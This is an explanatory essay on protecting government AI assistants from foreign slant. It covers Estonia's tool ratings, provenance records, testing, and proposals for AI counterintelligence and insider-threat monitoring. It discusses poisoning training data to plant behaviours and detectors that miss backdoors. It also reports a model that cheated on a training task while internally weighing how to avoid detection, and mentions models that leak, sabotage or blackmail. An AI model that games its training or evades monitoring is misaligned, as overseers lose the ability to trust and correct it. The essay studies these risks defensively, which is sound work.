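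A ministry's procedures can also shrink an effect before it reaches a decision. Suppose the rules of the signalling tender give 60 per cent of the marks to price, 20 per cent to security and 20 per cent to service. If the assistant raises the manufacturer's security score by 5 points out of 100, its total rises by:

0.20 × 5 = 1 point

The slant changes the winner only if the manufacturer would otherwise have lost by less than a point, and most tenders are probably not that close. But such rules also tend to include conditions that a bidder must meet to take part. If the missing document described a flaw that should have excluded the manufacturer, omitting the document would keep the manufacturer in the competition, where it could win on price even if nobody's opinion of it had changed.

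## Safeguards for government assistants and the evidence for them

A tender's marking rules can reduce the effect of an assistant's slant on a decision, although nobody designed them for that. Governments have also adopted some safeguards aimed at AI itself, and researchers have proposed many more. Most of these act on one of the four links between a foreign state's access to an assistant and a changed decision. The state's chance of success is the product of the four links' probabilities, so halving any one of them halves the total, and a ministry can sensibly start with the link that is cheapest to weaken.

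### Bans and ratings by country of origin

The simplest way to deny a foreign state access is to refuse products from its companies. Australia and Taiwan barred DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025, and Estonia has never allowed its state agencies to use it. ERR News' *Estonia warns public to avoid DeepSeek, Qwen and Botastico AI platforms* reports that in November 2026 Estonia's Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs published green, yellow or red ratings for 14 widely used tools, bringing the total rated to 25. The ministry produced the ratings with the state's IT centre and the security company Cybernetica.

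DeepSeek, Qwen and Botastico, an Estonian customer-service chatbot, were rated red. According to Äripäev's *Ministeerium* (2026), the ministry thinks Estonian agencies, companies and private people should never use these three.

Most of the reasons concern spying. Alibaba's Qwen chat service may process users' data in China and train models on it. Botastico had no proof that it met a recognised security standard and no confidentiality clause, and part of its data processing was unclear. The ministry's objections to DeepSeek included processing in China, Chinese law and a lack of independent evidence of compliance. Only one objection, "documented risks of censorship and influence", concerned its answers. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service had already complained about these. Its *Chinese artificial intelligence distorts perceptions* states that DeepSeek hides key information and inserts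 Chinese propaganda when it discusses Estonia's security.

China's foreign ministry routinely responds to such measures by saying that it opposes stretching the idea of national security and politicising trade and technology, a position that HK01's *愛沙尼亞政府籲停用3款AI工具 包括DeepSeek和通義千問* repeats. Estonia can answer that one of its own companies also got a red rating, and that Bürokratt, the state's own chatbot network, got only a yellow. But the review does not seem to have treated all foreign law alike. It counted Chinese law against DeepSeek but gave Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini green ratings, even though both companies are subject to American law.

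Äripäev's *Ekspert näeb ministeeriumi AI-valgusfooris vastuolusid* (2026) reports another objection, from the AI expert Priit Kallas. He considers the ratings a sensible first step but finds it contradictory that Copilot is green while ChatGPT, Claude and Bürokratt require caution. Copilot has relied heavily on the same OpenAI models as ChatGPT, so their different ratings are unlikely to reflect what the models learned in training and more likely reflect contracts and data handling. Officials would be wrong to take a green rating to mean that the answers are balanced. Dan Bogdanov of Cybernetica also warned that a green rating does not replace users' own checks, because terms and security features can change abruptly.

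A ban can also miss models derived from the banned one. Estonia's red rating applies to Alibaba's chat service, and an agency that ran Qwen's weights on its own server would avoid nearly every problem the assessors listed while keeping whatever slant the weights contain. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a letter to the White House from the Little Tech Association, an American group of start-ups. The letter accepts stricter procurement rules for models that companies in an adversary's jurisdiction control or operate, but argues that publicly available weights run at home should be exempt. This distinction is reasonable for preventing spying and withdrawal, but it exempts the case in which slant is the main remaining risk.

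Cursor, an American programming tool that Estonia rated green or yellow, shows how easily a derived model can go unnoticed. In March 2026 the company released Composer 2 without mentioning that the model was based on Kimi K2.5, from Moonshot AI in Beijing. Financial Express' *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy* reports that within hours an outside developer found an internal label beginning with "kimi-k2p5". The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Kimi employees with the discovery. Cursor apologised and said about a quarter of the computing behind the model had gone into the Chinese base. It used the same base again in May, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026).

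In November two committees of the US House of Representatives reported, after a months-long investigation, that Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash were using Chinese models (Constantin, 2026, *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*). According to the committees, Cursor's maker "plans to explore phasing out" such models because of geopolitical risk (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models*). Cursor's Composer model is used to write software, not to brief ministers, and nobody has shown that it favours China. Cursor's motive was probably money, since Composer 2 cost a tenth as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 per unit of input text, and the company apparently wasn't trying to evade a ban.

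A ban on a foreign chat service is easy to announce, and it should stop the service from collecting data on devices where officials obey it. Nobody appears to have compared the answers officials receive before and after a ban, so it is unknown whether a ban makes those answers any less slanted.

### Records of a model's origin

A buyer could spot derived models more reliably if each model came with a signed record of its origin. The developer would state which base model it started from, which data it used and who did the training, and add a digital signature tied to the exact weights file. If the base model had a record too, the buyer could trace the model back to its original source. Banerjee and Aarne propose something similar, with auditable records of what data developers used and where it came from, and logs that nobody can alter undetected.

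Providing this information should take a developer little work for a new model, because the information already exists. It is harder for older models and for models trained on data that the developer collected carelessly or would rather not discuss.

The main weakness is that a signature proves who made a statement, not that it is true. SolarWinds' customers received a validly signed update containing code that Russian hackers had added. Cursor could have signed an accurate record of its own training that left out the first quarter of the computing used to make Composer 2. The label that revealed Composer 2's ancestry did so by accident, and a company that meant to hide a model's ancestry would have changed the label.

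A ministry could make origin records more useful by requiring the supplier to name every base model and treating a false or missing entry as grounds for ending the contract. Such a term would have given Cursor's staff a reason to ask their lawyers before publishing. However, there seems to be no public test of whether origin records would expose a supplier determined to deceive a government, and they cannot reveal a loyalty that someone planted in the base model without its developer's knowledge.

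### Apertus and open training data

The training data for Switzerland's Apertus is public, so outsiders can check it directly instead of trusting a record that describes it. Some evidence suggests that this kind of access helps. The teams that found the planted objective in the exercise by Marks and colleagues had the training data, and researchers have found large amounts of state media in open collections of web pages.

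But somebody still has to look. Apertus learned from about 15 trillion tokens of text. If a typical document has 1,000 tokens, a number assumed for illustration, that makes 15 billion documents. Suppose an attacker had slipped in 250 tainted ones, the number that was enough to plant gibberish in smaller models. They would make up one document in 60 million. A team that read a million documents chosen at random would have this chance of seeing at least one:

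1 − (1 − 250 / 15,000,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1.7%

A search for one manufacturer's name would be far quicker, but only a team that already suspected the manufacturer would run it. Even then, the team would have to tell planted praise from ordinary advertising.

Openness makes inspection possible, but nobody is obliged to do it. No government has publicly reported searching Apertus's training data for foreign influence before giving the model to officials. Openness also lowers quality somewhat, and a weaker model makes more errors of its own. Most governments can't afford to train a model from scratch often, but they could download Apertus and pay a few people to search its data for much less money.

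### Testing at purchase and after every update

If a model's weights might already contain a slant, a ministry has to test the model's answers. The matched-pair test, in which testers swap the supplier's name in otherwise identical tender documents, needs no access to the weights, so it also works on rented models. Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing models in the specific circumstances where officials will use them, and validating their reliability continuously rather than once at purchase. Graves makes the same point by comparing models to staff with security clearances, whom agencies vet again because people and threats change.

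Testing an assistant after each update takes little staff time if its answers are choices that a program can count, such as "admit" or "exclude". If a person must judge 1,000 written answers at three minutes each, one test takes 50 hours. Testing monthly updates would then take 600 hours a year, over a third of one official's working time.

Frequent testing also creates false alarms. With a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm each time, 12 tests of a perfectly even-handed model would produce at least one in 46 per cent of years:

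1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46

If a test suggests a slant, the ministry can repeat it with fresh documents before acting. If it acts only when both tests detect a slant, the yearly risk of a false alarm falls to about 3 per cent. But if each test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real slant, both will detect it only 64 per cent of the time, so the ministry will miss more real slants. Larger tests can partly make up for this.

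The ministry also needs to know when the supplier has updated the model. Woodward and Rogoyski advise customers to seek notice and transition periods in their contracts, so that a service cannot end suddenly. The same clause could require notice before a supplier replaces the model, and let the ministry keep the old version until it has finished testing. Smaller customers may not have the bargaining power to get these terms.

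In the laboratory, detectors and inspectors have reliably found some planted behaviours but missed others, so finding nothing is only modest reassurance. Running the tests through officials' normal accounts, at ordinary times of day, would make it harder for a supplier that hosts the assistant to give testers special answers.

### Controlling what the assistant reads

A ministry can reduce the influence of planted text by blocking its assistant from retrieving known propaganda sites, or by letting it retrieve only approved sources. Blocking is easier to maintain but less strict, and it misses a lot of propaganda because other websites carry copies of state media articles. Berlin's BärGPT already uses a store of official documents, although its operators built it to give relevant answers and not specifically to resist foreign influence.

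Someone has to keep a list of approved sources up to date, and the list will be least useful on obscure subjects, where planted material is most effective. If the transport ministry approves only regulators, courts and a few newspapers, a search about one model of signalling equipment may return nothing. That is better than a page of the manufacturer's brochures, if the assistant reports the gap instead of answering from its training data. An impatient official may then search the open web herself and paste what she finds into the assistant.

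An approved list of sources cannot keep out incoming letters and lobbying papers, but a ministry can have the software show, beside each point in a summary, the author and date of the document it came from. This costs little and would prevent a manufacturer's claim from being presented as fact without its source. None of the experiments on slanted assistants compared officials using an approved list with officials using the open web, so the benefit of a list is plausible but unmeasured.

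### Asking a second model

Banerjee suggests comparing answers from different developers' models. This requires a second model, but governments may acquire one anyway. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend at least two independent suppliers, preferably under the jurisdiction of different producer states, plus an open-weight model in reserve. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs American national-security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers. Both measures concern control and continuity of service, but officials can also use the additional model to check the first one's answers.

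It fails when the models share data or ancestry. Suppose each of two models leaves a security flaw out of its summary with probability *p*, and the correlation between their omissions is *r*. The chance that both leave it out is:

P(both omit) = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

If *p* is 20 per cent and the models are independent, both omit the flaw 4 per cent of the time. If their correlation is 0.5, both omit it 12 per cent of the time, and two copies of one model under different names would both omit it 20 per cent of the time. A team that compared Composer 2 with Kimi K2.5 without knowing about the shared base would have thought it had two independent checks, when the second partly repeated the first.

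Truly independent models are scarce. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index by the Center for a New American Security in which the top 50 base models all come from the United States or China. A European ministry that wants a model from neither country may have to accept a weaker one. Even models that don't share a base model are trained on much of the same web text, which is how Chinese state media could affect American models.

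Models can also disagree for many reasons unrelated to foreign influence. If two uncompromised models gave different recommendations on 15 per cent of the hypothetical ministry's 4,000 assisted drafts, officials would have 600 disagreements a year to investigate and would soon stop checking them. Counting which side each model favours over a few hundred tenders would be more informative than investigating individual disagreements. Agreement between the models should offer little reassurance unless the ministry knows where both came from.

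### Notes, original documents and dissent

The remaining safeguards are meant for cases where a slanted answer has already reached an official. One is to attach a short note to each brief on what the assistant contributed. The note would list the documents the official gave the assistant, the points she took from its answer and the original documents she opened herself. At two minutes each, notes for 4,000 briefs a year would take about 133 hours.

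Warning people that an assistant was biased did not protect them from its influence when they wrote with it, so there is little reason to expect that filling in a note on how an assistant was used for a brief would protect an official. The note might help her director, who would otherwise not know, for example, that five points came from a summary of 40 documents and that the official had opened only two of them. But the director might soon stop reading the notes, and officials cannot list influence they failed to notice. No published trial seems to have tested whether such notes change what a minister decides. They would more certainly be useful as a record of which briefs to reopen if the assistant later proved unreliable.

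Reading the original documents protects against omissions, which no amount of checking the summary will reveal. The official can read a few key papers and write down her own view before she asks the assistant. A colleague without access to the summary can also read the whole file for a random sample of briefs. In the invented ministry, 60 slanted drafts a year got past ordinary review. If colleagues independently checked 5 per cent of all assisted briefs and recognised the slant half the time, the chance of catching at least one would be:

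1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.5)⁶⁰ ≈ 78%

At three hours per file, the 200 checks would take 600 hours. That seems worthwhile against a broad slant, but the checks are almost no use against a narrow one. If only one slanted draft got through each year, the chance of catching it would fall to 2.5 per cent. A ministry worried about a single tender should have someone read everything on the most valuable tenders and sample the rest.

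An obvious objection to reading the originals is that officials use assistants because they have no time to read 40 documents. Independent reading takes back some of the time the assistant saved, and a department that had cut staff because of those savings might not have time for it. The case for reading the originals is strong in principle, but whether busy officials would do it properly is also untested.

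Assigned dissent gives one person the job of arguing against the draft. Israel's military intelligence set up a unit to do this after it misjudged the threat of war in 1973. The unit did not prevent the surprise attack of October 2023, although it is impossible to tell from one failure how many smaller errors it corrected. Support from psychological experiments is also limited. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that people produced more original ideas after hearing someone who sincerely disagreed than after hearing someone playing the part.

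For an AI-assisted brief, a dissenter's instructions probably matter more than whether she believes what she argues. In experiments, adding a second reader or a group has done little to correct computer errors and shared biases. A dissenter working from the same summary might argue well and still miss a flaw that the summary left out. She would need the original documents, time to search for others, and either no assistant or one not derived from the same model. Nobody appears to have tested whether assigned dissent can counter a slanted assistant.

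Testing all three would not be hard. A ministry could tell staff to expect a drill some time during the year, temporarily instruct the assistant to leave one important fact out of its summaries for a practice tender, and count how many teams notice with each procedure. Banerjee and Aarne want the American government to organise red-team exercises, in which friendly experts play the attacker, but at AI companies. Intelligence staff would test the security of the developers' systems, and private firms would try to poison leading models. These exercises would provide evidence on whether attackers can gain access and change a model's answers, but not on how officials respond to those answers.

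### Four proposals for institutions

Safeguards that depend on each official's diligence tend to lapse, and several authors would prefer to put a specific person in charge of them. Graves proposes an AI counterintelligence officer, employed by the agency and not the supplier, with a security clearance, a counterintelligence background and enough technical knowledge to understand what model auditors produce. Each day the officer would check which AI systems had used which data and helped with which reports, and whether they behaved differently in important work than in routine work, though most oddities would turn out to be innocent.

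The officer would also compare a model's answers with evidence of what happened inside it. Graves points to a method from Anthropic, natural language autoencoders, that partly translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. In one case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, and the translation included considerations about avoiding detection that did not appear in the model's visible answer. This is promising, but Anthropic both developed the method and reported the result. A ministry that rents a model can examine the model's internal activity only if the supplier allows it.

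If a model proved unreliable, the officer would carry out a damage assessment to find the judgements that the agency should reopen. A supplier could not do this because it does not know the agency's secrets or decisions. The agency would have to pay a salary or two and keep the records, a burden that small ministries might share. Graves reports no trial of this proposal, but damage assessments have been used in cases of human spies, and her suggestion to use them here is useful even if the officer never finds foreign influence.

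Pistillo and colleagues would instead extend existing insider-threat programmes to cover AI models. Agencies would test models under adversarial conditions, monitor them continuously, and block and report any action that the agency had not intended. Written rules, like those for staff, would define which behaviour disqualifies a model from access. If a model behaved in that way, the agency would contain it, withdraw its permissions and hold a formal review.

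This has the advantage of using existing offices. But Pistillo and colleagues designed it for models that leak, sabotage or blackmail, and a monitor looking for forbidden actions would not flag a well-written brief that omits a document. The rules would need a further ground for disqualification, such as an unexplained preference for one supplier across hundreds of matched tests. Nobody has shown that the extended programmes would catch a slanted assistant. Apollo Research, the memorandum's main author, evaluates AI models and would benefit from more demand for testing.

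The Foundation for American Innovation wants Congress to create an evaluator outside the executive branch, either within the Government Accountability Office or as a new body. It would have legal authority to test both government models and the commercial ones that most offices use, and would report to Congress and publish what it could. Independent researchers could start testing the commercial models at once. The foundation argues that developers might welcome the evaluator, because a company under pressure to plant a loyalty in its model could truthfully reply that the evaluator would find it. But laboratory inspectors often miss planted behaviour, so that reply would overstate the evaluator's chance of finding it.

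The proposal would add little protection against foreign influence in Washington, since the foundation says the executive already has every reason to catch foreign tampering. It could matter more abroad, because published results from an American body that did not answer to the president would give Swiss or Austrian officials better evidence about American models than they have now. Those countries could also set up evaluators answering to their own parliaments. The foundation warns, though, that the access needed to check a model can also be used to shape it, and a parliamentary body could be tempted to use it that way.

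Woodward and Rogoyski's strategy is the broadest of the four, and the only one with estimated costs. It combines diplomatic guarantees of access with forms of control that countries without a leading AI developer can afford:

| Form of control | Estimated cost | Risk it is meant to reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Running open-weight or licensed models on domestic computers | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Withdrawal of a foreign model |
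| Legal control of data and power to audit systems | Modest | Foreign access to sensitive data |
| Adapting open-weight models to national languages and needs | Under 10 million dollars per model | Neglect by the market |
| Independent testing and trained staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Inability to judge models |

Woodward and Rogoyski describe these figures as orders of magnitude. Only the last row deals directly with slanted answers, because they wrote the strategy in response to the June 2026 directive and worried mainly about losing access. The first row could even add a source of slant. The strongest open-weight backup model at the moment may well be Chinese, so an Austrian ministry that lost its usual model could end up drafting with one it had never tested for slant.

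Customers who hold a model's weights also need the hardware to run them. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors for running its Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore want customers to store weights locally, have enough computing power to run them and regularly practise switching over. These practice days would also be a good time to run the matched-pair test on the reserve model.

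### The cost of too much caution

Every safeguard so far takes time, adds expense or lowers quality, and there is no publicly confirmed case of the influence it guards against, so critics can fairly ask whether officials should give up useful tools for it. Lisett Reimann-Erik, who is responsible for national cyber risks at the Estonian ministry, said that people and businesses cannot avoid using AI. Meinhardt and colleagues report that sovereign versions of American cloud services are more expensive and harder to run than the ordinary versions. They advise governments to widen their choices without losing access to the best models, for example by using open-source AI. An assistant that makes more mistakes can also lead to worse decisions than a slightly slanted one, and it will do so on every subject.

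The more practical worry is that if strict rules make the approved tool slow or weak, officials may go back to private accounts, where the ministry has no tests, source controls or records. Swiss members of parliament were reportedly uploading confidential papers to ChatGPT and Claude before they had an assistant of their own.

An invented example shows how this can defeat a safeguard. Suppose a ministry's officials would receive 1,000 slanted answers a year without protection. Light safeguards stop half of them, and everyone uses the approved assistant, so 500 remain. Strict safeguards stop 70 per cent, but three in ten questions now go to private accounts that are equally slanted and have no protection:

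700 × 0.30 + 300 = 510

The stricter rules leave slightly more slanted answers than the lighter ones. They are worth having only if fewer than about 29 per cent of questions move to private accounts. The calculation may overstate the critics' case, since private accounts could use several models that do not all favour the same state. But it also understates the harm from private accounts, because it leaves out the secrets that officials would type into them.

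It is unclear how many officials would switch to unapproved tools if the rules were tightened. The risk that they would is a reason to measure the use of such tools first, but not a general reason to leave the rules loose. The risk also varies by safeguard. Few officials will open a private account because their ministry tests its assistant every month or adds an author's name beside each point in a summary. They are more likely to do so in response to bans, closed document stores or much weaker models.

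Estonia is trying to offer an alternative alongside its bans. *Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the country's Information System Authority (RIA), describes a project called Aruait that aims to let public bodies use AI assistants securely. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Mida peaks teadma AI-ohtudest?* (2026) advises organisations to include an AI policy in their data and security rules and to train staff who share information with such tools. The old flight experiments suggest that training may help less with omissions.

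A ministry can also keep most of the assistant's benefit by matching the safeguards to the stakes of each decision. The official in the transport ministry does not need a second model or an assigned dissenter to shorten a letter about parking permits. For the signalling tender, a day of independent reading would cost very little compared with the contract, and she could still use the assistant for the first draft.
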